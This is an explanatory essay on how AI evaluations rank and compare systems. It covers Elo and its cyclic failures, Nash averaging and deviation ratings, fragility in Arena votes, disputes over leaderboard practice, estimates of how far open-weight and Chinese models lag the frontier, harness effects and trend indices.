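| A | – | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | – | 50% |

All three win half their contests, so their fitted ratings are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair, although A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 70% of the time. More contests would make the ratings more precise but would not correct these predictions. No set of ratings can match the 70% win rates, because a 70% chance corresponds to a lead of 147 Elo points, and A would have to be 147 points above B, B 147 above C, and C 147 above A. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, ratings can reproduce a table of win rates only if the log-odds (the natural logarithms of the odds) add up to zero around every loop of three systems. Here each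 is 0.847, and they add up to 2.54.

A publisher could avoid the problem by printing the win rate for every pair of systems. Three systems would require only three win rates, the same as the number of ratings, but 129 systems would require 8,256, many of them for pairs that have rarely or never been compared.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed multidimensional Elo as a compromise. It keeps the rating and adds a short list of numbers, c, for each system:

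P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j + c_i'Ωc_j)

The ratings are now in natural-log units, each worth about 174 Elo points. If every system has two extra numbers, x and y, the new term is x_i y_j − y_i x_j. Exchanging the two systems reverses the term's sign, so any advantage it gives one system is an equal disadvantage for the other. Giving each system several skills and adding them up with fixed weights would not allow cycles of wins, because the weighted sum would again be a single rating.

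Each system's extra numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the center of a chart. The new term equals the length of i's arrow times the length of j's arrow times the sine of the angle from i to j, measured anticlockwise. The cycle is reproduced when all three systems have a rating of zero and arrows of equal length set 120 degrees apart. A 70% chance needs log-odds of 0.847, and the sine of 120 degrees is 0.866, so the square of the length must be 0.847 / 0.866, or 0.978, which makes each arrow about 0.99 long.

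With that length, A's arrow ends at (0.99, 0), B's at (−0.495, 0.857) and C's at (−0.495, −0.857). For A against B the term is 0.99 × 0.857 − 0 × (−0.495) = 0.85, so A beats B with probability σ(0.85), or 70%. The angles from B to C and from C to A are also 120 degrees, so B beats C with probability 70%, and C beats A with probability 70%.

Balduzzi and colleagues fitted both kinds of rating to eight real Go programs, Zen and seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Three of them formed a cycle of wins. One AlphaGo version used a "value" network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a "policy" network, which suggests moves.

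| Contest | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) beats AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favorite in two of the three contests, and multidimensional Elo predicts the right one in all three. The close fit is limited evidence for the multidimensional model, because it uses 24 numbers, three for each of the eight programs, to fit only 28 pairings.

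### Copies in the pool

Cycles also make ratings depend on how many similar systems take part. Suppose C's developer enters an exact copy of C into the 70% cycle, and every system plays every other equally often. B's rating rises because it usually beats both C and the copy, and A's falls because it usually loses to both. The fitted ratings put B about 35 points above C and A about 35 below, so the model predicts B will beat A 60% of the time, even though A still beats B 70% of the time.

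Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging to remove this effect. They imagine two people who each choose a system, or a random mixture of systems, and each score the log-odds that their choice beats the other's. A Nash equilibrium is a mixture that no system beats on average. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the most evenly spread one. A system's Nash average is its average log-odds of beating the systems in that mixture, weighted by their shares.

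In the 70% cycle, the equilibrium gives each system a third of the weight, and each has a Nash average of zero. After the copy of C is added, C and the copy get a sixth each, A and B keep their thirds, and all the averages remain zero. If one system beats all the others, the equilibrium gives that system all the weight, and the Nash averages measure how well each system does against it.

Near-copies are harder to handle than exact ones. Suppose a copy of C beats C 51% of the time and matches its results against A and B. C's entire third of the equilibrium weight then goes to the copy, though C's rating falls only about two Elo points below the rest. In other cases, a small change in the results changes the ratings a lot. Suppose that A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has a tiny edge over A, the three form a cycle and have equal Nash averages.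 If A has the tiny edge, all the weight goes to A, and B falls about 260 points behind it. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge such jumps, and also that the method doesn't let users choose the weights, though they may have good reasons for their own.

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to games with any number of players. It treats Arena as a three-player game in which two players each choose a model and the third chooses the prompt. The third player's payoff is the winner's margin, which rewards prompts that separate the models.

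The method finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of choices in which no player would do better by always making the same choice. A model's deviation rating is the expected change in payoff for a player who abandons the pattern and always picks that model. The rating is therefore zero or negative, and the best models have ratings closest to zero. The algorithm selects the pattern that makes the expected loss from deviating as large as possible, which determines each model's rating uniquely. For two opposed players, the deviation rating equals the Nash average minus a constant.

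Marris and colleagues prove that adding exact copies of a model or prompt leaves deviation ratings unchanged, so a developer could not raise its model's rating by submitting the same favorable prompt a thousand times. The proof also covers a new entrant whose results are a weighted mixture of existing ones, but it doesn't establish that a near-copy with slightly different results will have a small effect.

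Arena compares only two models on each prompt, so Marris and colleagues also tried the method on LiveBench, a benchmark that gave every model the same 18 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place. Each had its own strength, such as generating code for Claude and summarizing for Gemini. The tie is a fair description of four models with different strengths, but a company that needs a model for coding would learn more from the coding scores.

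### How often real comparisons form cycles

If people's preferences were unrelated, cycles would be likely among a large number of options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, for preferences drawn at random, the probability that n options contain no cycle is at most 17/18 raised to the power of n/3, with n/3 rounded down. For 129 options, the number of models in a large set of Arena votes, the probability of a cycle would be at least 91%.

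Results from real voters and real games are much more orderly. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat every other model more than half the time in a selection of early Arena votes, so no cycle involved the leader. The votes did not meet stricter conditions that also restrict the sizes of the margins. *Game Arena* (2026) found no cycles among eight models that played Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion, and Elo ratings and two voting methods ranked the models in the same order. In the strategy games of *GENSTRAT*, the model higher on the leaderboard had the better average margin in 41 of the 47 pairs that met, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant.

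Language models that judge other models' answers are less consistent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took groups of three systems and had two OpenAI models compare their answers to the same instructions, two at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4 to 8% of the instructions, most often when the three systems were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21 to 23%, barely better than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. On more than 96% of the instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences reversed when the order of the answers changed.

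These inconsistencies mostly cancelled out over many instructions. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 systems and had GPT-4-Turbo judge each pair of answers in both orders, they found no cycle in the average win rates. But the margins were not perfectly consistent. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the 20 systems, tied with GPT-4o. GPT-4o won 68% of its contests with Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

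Such deviations are enough to change the rankings on a leaderboard that compares every system with one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues made 20 rankings, using each system in turn as the opponent, and only 20% of the systems had the same rank in all of them. A round-robin tournament scored with the Bradley–Terry model agreed better with Arena's human votes than the usual method did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.86 rather than 0.82 when both methods corrected for answer length.

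### Whether a richer model predicts better

The Bradley–Terry model can be wrong even when there are no cycles, because it also requires win rates to follow its curve. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and Arena votes, and rejected it on all of them. They then measured how well various models predicted each result from the earlier ones. The table gives each model's average prediction error. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.693.

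| Dataset | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Tennis | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Hearthstone (card game) | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

In tennis, the richer models did worse because most players had too few matches to estimate the extra numbers. Tang and colleagues find the same effect in simulations, where Elo does best when data are sparse and falls behind when they are plentiful. The richer models beat Elo on the Hearthstone data, which cover only 27 players with about 4,600 games each. Arena's data are even denser, with about 23,000 votes per model, so a large cyclic component should have been easy to detect. Elo's tiny lead there suggests that the votes contain little cyclic structure.

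In international relations, by contrast, a common single-number index has predicted contests poorly. Researchers often measure national power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's share of the world total on six measures, such as military spending, energy use and population. Power has many dimensions, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how hard it is to reduce it to such a measure. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the ratio of two states' capabilities predicts the outcome of military disputes, and found it "barely better than random guessing". A machine-learning model that used the same underlying data was "an order of magnitude better". The result need not carry over to AI systems. The national index counts resources and gives them fixed, equal weights, while Elo ratings are calculated from the contests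 they are meant to predict. States also choose their disputes, often considering who would win, while Arena assigns the opponents. And the learned model could change how the components combine as well as their weights, so its success doesn't prove that a better-weighted single index would have failed.

On Arena, the clearest departure from the Bradley–Terry model occurs between related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 contests without a tie, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues explain this with an old idea from the theory of choice. Two similar answers share most of their virtues and faults, so voters decide on the few details that differ, and the better answer wins more reliably than it would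 between unrelated models, where more depends on taste.

For two versions of the same model, the actual log-odds were 1.37 times what the ratings implied, so a predicted win rate of 70% was actually 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. The multiplier for versions falls to 1.19 if a tie counts as half a win for each side, as on Arena. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the multiplier for versions was 1.23, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 2.37.

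Correcting for this effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, and statistical models that allow cycles were almost no better at predicting held-out votes. A developer can therefore mostly trust the ratings for the order, but direct votes between its new and old versions are a better measure of how often users will prefer the new one.

### How few votes decide first place

The order can still be fragile when two systems are close. Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing just two of 57,477 Arena votes moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another.

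| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two votes, the runner-up unexpectedly lost to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena, which ranked 43rd and 45th. A vote affects a rating in proportion to how unexpected it is. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss affects its rating nine times as much as a win, so one careless or eccentric vote in a lopsided contest can outweigh several ordinary ones.

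Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking, and removing two votes at random would be far less likely to change the leader. The result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, and the basketball figure shows that such ties also occur outside AI. MT-bench was more robust, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be because its questions were carefully written and its judges were experts. It also had only six models, so the gaps between adjacent ratings tend to be larger. Replacing human judges with language models did not clearly make the rankings more or less stable.

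Arena publishes margins of error, which reveal some of these ties but don't fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues found cases in which one model was the sole leader even after accounting for the margins, but no longer was once a small fraction of the votes was removed.

### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Margins of error also do not account for how developers can influence which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) alleged that Arena let a few companies privately test several versions of a model and withdraw the scores they didn't like. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release.

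The best of many scores is biased upward, because a high score is partly luck. If 27 equally good variants each had a rating with a standard error of five points, the highest would be about ten points too high on average. That is a large part of the 25-point gap between first and eighth place in November 2026. The bias shrinks as the chosen variant receives new votes, provided that the public rating relies on them.

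A second charge concerned access to data, of which Google had received about 19.2% of Arena's total and OpenAI about 20.4%, according to the paper. It estimates that even limited additional data from Arena could raise a model's score on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms. A company that trains on such data may improve more at pleasing Arena's voters than at other work. Arena had also retired many models, which the paper says made the rankings less reliable. The Bradley–Terry model can place two systems on one scale only if chains of wins and losses connect them, and retiring models leaves fewer new contests to form those chains.

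The critics had a stake because they had submitted their own model, Aya Expanse. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, they say they began the study after noticing that Aya Expanse appeared in fewer contests than proprietary models.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena (now Arena) thanked the critics for their feedback and said it planned improvements after talking with them. But it called one of their claims unsupported by evidence and defended the integrity of its platform. It said that it shows the best models more often, whoever developed them, to give users a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of the best models.

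That policy may explain much of the difference in data without any favoritism. But a company whose models appear more often still has an advantage, because it collects more examples of what Arena's voters ask and prefer. The policy also doesn't resolve the objection to private testing. A company that can choose which of several hidden scores to publish has an advantage over one that must publish its only score, even if both companies' models meet the same opponents equally often.

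## Measuring how far one system is ahead of another

Rank is a poor measure of how far apart two systems are. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released newer models, and it would have fallen just as far if each had been only one point ahead. A gap in points is more informative, but few readers know what a 50-point gap means on any of these scales, so evaluators translate points into the odds of solving a task or into months of progress.

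### From points to odds

CAISI fits the simplest version of item response theory, which gives every task the same slope. A lead of a given size therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on easy and hard tasks alike:

leader's odds / follower's odds = 10^(gap in points / 400)

In May 2026 CAISI described the scale as tripling the odds every 200 points. This is the same rule rounded, since 200 points multiply the odds by the square root of 10, or 3.16. By the rounded rule, GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the odds by 12.5 instead of 14. The formula implies these chances of success:

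| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

The same lead can look like 9 percentage points or 51, depending on how hard the tasks are. The lead is also uncertain, because each index score has a 95% margin of error of 28 index points. If the errors are independent, the lead is 460 plus or minus 40 index points, or between 11 and 18 times the odds.

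The factor of 14 applies to the odds of success on a single task, and benchmark totals usually show a much smaller factor. On the cybersecurity test, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%, an odds ratio of about 5. On SWE-Bench Verified they scored 81% and 74%, a ratio of 1.5. The ratios are smaller partly because totals mix tasks of different difficulty. For example, a weaker system might have chances of 1%, 50% and 99% on three tasks, an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds, the stronger system's chances are 12%, 93% and almost 100%, an average of 69%. The odds ratio between the two averages is 2.2. GPT-5.5's lead may also really vary by domain, which a single factor can't represent.

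### From points to months

A gap in months is easier to picture than a gap in points, and there are two ways to calculate it. One is to divide the gap in points by the rate at which the leading side has been gaining them. The other is to find the date when the leading side had the trailing system's current score and count the months since.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 Pro stood at 157.7. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the 6.1-point gap is worth about five months. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and widened the gap to between six and seven months.

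Measuring a lag by looking back at earlier models requires choosing which release date to count from. Kimi K2.6 scores almost halfway between GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November and scores 153.5. Going by these two models alone, the lag is more than eight months if one counts from GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 outscores, and five months if one counts from Gemini 3 Pro, which is still ahead of it.

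Dividing the gap by the pace of progress also has a weakness, because progress is uneven. If DeepSeek V4 Pro is level with GPT-5, as CAISI found, then GPT-5 was at about 800 on CAISI's scale in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 999 in February 2026, a gain of about 33 points a month, and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 in April, a gain of about 100 a month. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap of 460 points equals 14 months at the first pace and less than five at the second. A lag calculated this way should be reported with the period used to measure the pace.

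### Why CAISI and DeepSeek disagree

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The results showed a lag of about eight months, which puts the model on a par with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI summarizes them, put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

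The six-month gap between these estimates comes mainly from PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, three tests that DeepSeek's report did not include. On these, DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 56.3%. DeepSeek's claim looks fair on the other six tests, where V4 Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%.

CAISI's weights make the three tests count for more. It weights the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. Among the nine benchmarks, the only cybersecurity test and the only abstract reasoning test therefore get a fifth of the weight each, and PortBench gets a tenth. That makes half the total for three tests, while the three mathematics tests, on which all four systems scored at least 90%, share a fifth. (The full fit also used older benchmarks, so the exact shares differ.)

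Two of the three tests were held out, so developers should not have been able to train on them. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote ARC-AGI-2, and a few outside parties may have seen the set that CAISI used. The third test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, comes from a public platform for practising hacking, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Claude Opus 4.6 nearly as far on it (14 points) as on the held-out tests (16 and 17 points). Leaked answers on the public tests are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks.

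### Different gaps under one name

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, while Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. But Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is Chinese and closed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American and open-weight.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 ECI points. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. Epoch's estimate does not include DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model behind CAISI's eight-month estimate, because it had no ECI in this dataset.

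Epoch thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and because it leaves out closed models without enough public results, even if they are their developers' best. However, Epoch averages the lag over all days, which usually gives a longer lag than measuring it when an open model is released, as CAISI did. The lag is shortest on the day a new open model appears and then grows until the next one.

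GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, allows a cleaner comparison because several evaluators assessed the same model. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also matched it with Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks, but with the older Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks on whole networks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it on the Artificial Analysis index with GPT-5.4, which is only 3.4 months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the ECI.

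| Evaluator | Trailing system | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | overall index | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight model each day | ECI | 4 months, or 6 if ties don't count |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall index | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber index | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short cyber tasks | 4 months |
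| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 months |

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag alone range from 3.4 to almost seven months, nearly as wide a spread as in the whole table. Much of the disagreement between published lags must therefore come from the choice of tests and dates rather than real differences between the trailing systems.

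The two government institutes agree closely about short cyber tasks. AISI regards the longer lag it found on network attacks as weaker evidence, because it has only a few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results, so its estimate of four to seven months does not contradict CAISI's estimate of eight, which also covers mathematics and science.

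The overall lag that CAISI reported fell from eight months to about six, but this does not prove that Chinese developers were catching up. The two reports tested models from different companies, and the July results included no test of abstract reasoning, a domain in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly.

A lag also describes only the past. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI stresses that GLM-5.2's results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. A defender who assumes that today's best attack tools will be free to download in four months is relying on a pattern from before those jumps.

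### National evaluators and private tests

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its best-known figure is the gap between US companies and their main foreign rivals. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It also notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding roughly steady.

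Part of that second disagreement may come from the scales. Suppose two systems score 50% and 70% one year, and their successors score 75% and 95% the next. The gap on an average of scores is 20 points in both years, but the odds ratio rises from 2.3 to 6.3, so the gap widens on a scale based on odds, like CAISI's.

CAISI's record on fairness is mixed but mostly reassuring. The title of its first DeepSeek evaluation included the phrase "Shortcomings and Risks", and CAISI listed cost and adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged. This language suits trade policy more than measurement. But later reports include results that favor Chinese developers. CAISI reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests, by 93.1% to 91.8%, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. For the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2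 report, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower. It also reproduced Z.ai's results on two public benchmarks to make sure that it was running the model properly.

A national evaluator can favor its own side without falsifying anything. It may write tests that resemble the work its country's companies train their models to do, and if the tests are private, nobody outside can check. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which prevents it from picking tests after seeing the results but does not remove this bias. It also tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services but runs the Chinese models on its own servers, so only OpenAI and Anthropic might have had a chance to see the private questions. That possibility is a reason for strict rules on data retention, but it is not evidence that either company trained on the questions.

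The argument for private tests is that public ones stop working once developers train on them. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. In CAISI's two reports, GLM-5.2 is within four points of the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 18 points behind it on the private PortBench. Some of this difference may arise because the two tests involve different kinds of programming. Still, a buyer who saw only the public score would probably overrate GLM-5.2.

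The best answer to both worries is a private test written by someone with no stake in the result. ARC-AGI-2 comes closest to this among CAISI's benchmarks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's deficit there is as large as on PortBench. This makes it less likely that CAISI created the deficit through its choice of questions, though a single outside test is weak evidence.

### The system and its set-up

An AI model takes a test inside a harness, the software that passes it the questions, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Changing the harness can affect the score more than changing the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% with different harnesses on the same day in September 2026.

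ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

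GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% then circulated next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. That comparison is invalid because GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness and the 99.9% did not, as TNW acknowledged after printing the comparison. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%. Its lead is then still 55 points, but more than a third of the advertised 92-point lead came from the difference in harness. Mixing harnesses can also change which system ranks higher. A rival with 70% in the Standard harness would beat GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% but lose to its 99.9%.

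OpenAI has a reasonable case for the adapter. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had been puzzling because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. Turning on two settings, which retain the model's reasoning and condense its history, tripled the score. A customer who builds a product with those settings on will care about the higher figure. An evaluator comparing companies can reasonably give every model the same harness or give each model its developer's best one, as long as a single table doesn't mix the two approaches.

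CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the system-level safeguards that their public versions have, to measure the most the models could do. With its ordinary settings, GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tests of writing software exploits. CAISI's cyber gap is therefore a fair estimate of the difference in underlying capability, but it overstates the advantage that an ordinary attacker would get from an American model.

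Even the same evaluator can get different scores from the same model and benchmark. CAISI reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but the assessment of Kimi K3 that it published with UK AISI two weeks later reported 24% for the same model. When two systems are tested on different occasions, a lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Reading overlapping intervals as ties

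If the intervals around two scores overlap, it is safest to treat the scores as tied at first. CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini 749 ± 46, so their intervals overlap between 772 and 795. To check whether the lead is real, one can calculate the margin of error of the difference, which for independent errors is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. The lead here is 51 and its margin is √(28² + 46²), or about 54, so the data are just compatible with no lead. CAISI treats the two models as similar and goes on to compare their costs, which is a sensible way to handle a tie.

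Treating overlapping intervals as a tie is a little too cautious. Two scores 45 points apart, each with a margin of 28, have overlapping intervals, but the margin of their difference is only 40, so the lead is probably real. The rule can also make a tie look like a lead if the error bars are narrower than the reader assumes. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives 95% intervals for its index but standard errors, which are about half as wide, for single benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 ± 1.5 on GPQA-Diamond and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 ± 2.0. These ranges don't overlap, but the lead is 4.6 points and the 95% margin of the difference is 4.9, so this is a tie.

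When an index is fitted to shared tests, the errors in different systems' scores are correlated, because a change in the estimated difficulty of one benchmark shifts many scores at once. Epoch AI accounts for this by resampling its benchmark scores many times, refitting the index each time, and comparing the two models within each refit. It counts an open model as having caught up if that model scores higher than the other in at least 5% of the refits.

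This rule favors the trailing side, which is why Epoch's lag is four months instead of six. It favors little-tested models most, because a wide interval makes it easier to tie with a stronger rival. Kimi K3's cyber score, for example, has a wider interval than other models' scores because UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone. Under a rule like Epoch's, Kimi K3 would appear to have caught up with newer models than a thoroughly tested system with the same score would. A tie means only that the tests have not separated two systems. To show that the systems are nearly equal, the whole interval for the difference between their scores has to lie within a range too small to matter.

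### When the gap needs a profile by domain

An overall gap is enough if the gaps in the separate domains are all about the same. If they differ by more than their margins of error, the overall gap may not match the gap in any domain. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one of the mathematics tests, while GPT-5.5 led by 39 points in cybersecurity. It would be misleading to tell either a mathematics tutor or a network defender that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind.

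A decision about one domain also requires a profile. GLM-5.2 lags by six months overall but by four months in cybersecurity, so a defender who relied on the overall figure would expect two more months to prepare than the cyber lag allows. CAISI handled this well by fitting a separate index to the cyber tests and reporting both results on its first page.

A separate lag for each domain is reliable only if the domain has enough informative tests. Splitting nine benchmarks into five domains leaves most domains with one or two tests, and the mathematics tests are so close to saturation that an apparent tie may hide a real lead. If a domain has a single test, or only saturated ones, reporting the raw scores with their margins is better than reporting a lag in months.

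## Tracking progress over time with an index

An index can show a trend over several years even if its errors are too large for it to rank two current rivals. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026, so a small change in how the index weights its tests could have reversed their order. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude Fable 5.2 scores 52 points higher than GPT-4. It is better at almost everything both systems can attempt, so nearly any mix of tests would show a large improvement.

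Ho and colleagues tested this 100 times, each time discarding a random part of their benchmarks, refitting the scale and remeasuring the rate of progress. The full set gave 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale. The reduced sets gave a median of 0.54, and 95% of them fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the estimated speed but not the finding that systems are improving quickly.

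Measuring a difference also removes any error that stays the same over time. If an evaluator's harness lowers every model's score by five points, the scores from 2023 and 2026 are both too low, but the gain between them is correct. An error that grows doesn't cancel. If developers train harder on well-known benchmarks every year, later scores are more inflated than earlier ones and progress looks too fast. Ho and colleagues looked for inflation by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers publish results with benchmarks they ignore. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, less than three months' progress at the average rate, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences just as large. This suggests that the inflation was small, but the comparison did not measure whether it was growing.

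Linking tests also lets researchers extend a trend after any single test has saturated, provided enough models have scores on both the old benchmarks and their harder replacements.

### How fast the frontier is rising

Ho and colleagues measured progress at the frontier by counting only models that set a new record when they came out. They estimated a rate of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which anchor the ECI, are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the published index, so one unit equals roughly 24 ECI points.

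| Period | Units a year | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025, one straight line | 0.55 | 13 |
| Before April 2024 | 0.35 | 8 |
| After April 2024 | 0.69 | 16 |
| Including models from before 2023, one straight line | 0.42 | 10 |

Epoch's more recent estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024 lies between the overall rate and the faster one.

The slower and faster rates can be checked against later results. Starting from GPT-4's score of 122 in March 2023, 13 months at the slower rate and another 31 at the faster one would bring the record to about 174 in November 2026, which matches Claude Fable 5.2's score. The match is partly luck, because the paper's estimate for GPT-4 converts to 125, and starting from there would give 177. Still, the paper's data ended in November 2025, so the faster pace seems to have lasted at least another year.

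A single straight line would have predicted progress less well at the time of the change. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as of the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose the least favorable date, just before the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning models set every record after October 2024.

### Checking the index against the time horizon

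An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, so Ho and colleagues tried to translate their scale into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. They took the models that METR had measured and picked about 60% of them at random. On these they fitted a straight line from estimated ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and then used the line to predict the horizons of the other 40%. The predictions had an R² of 0.85, which means that they accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm. The fitted relationship is

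time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

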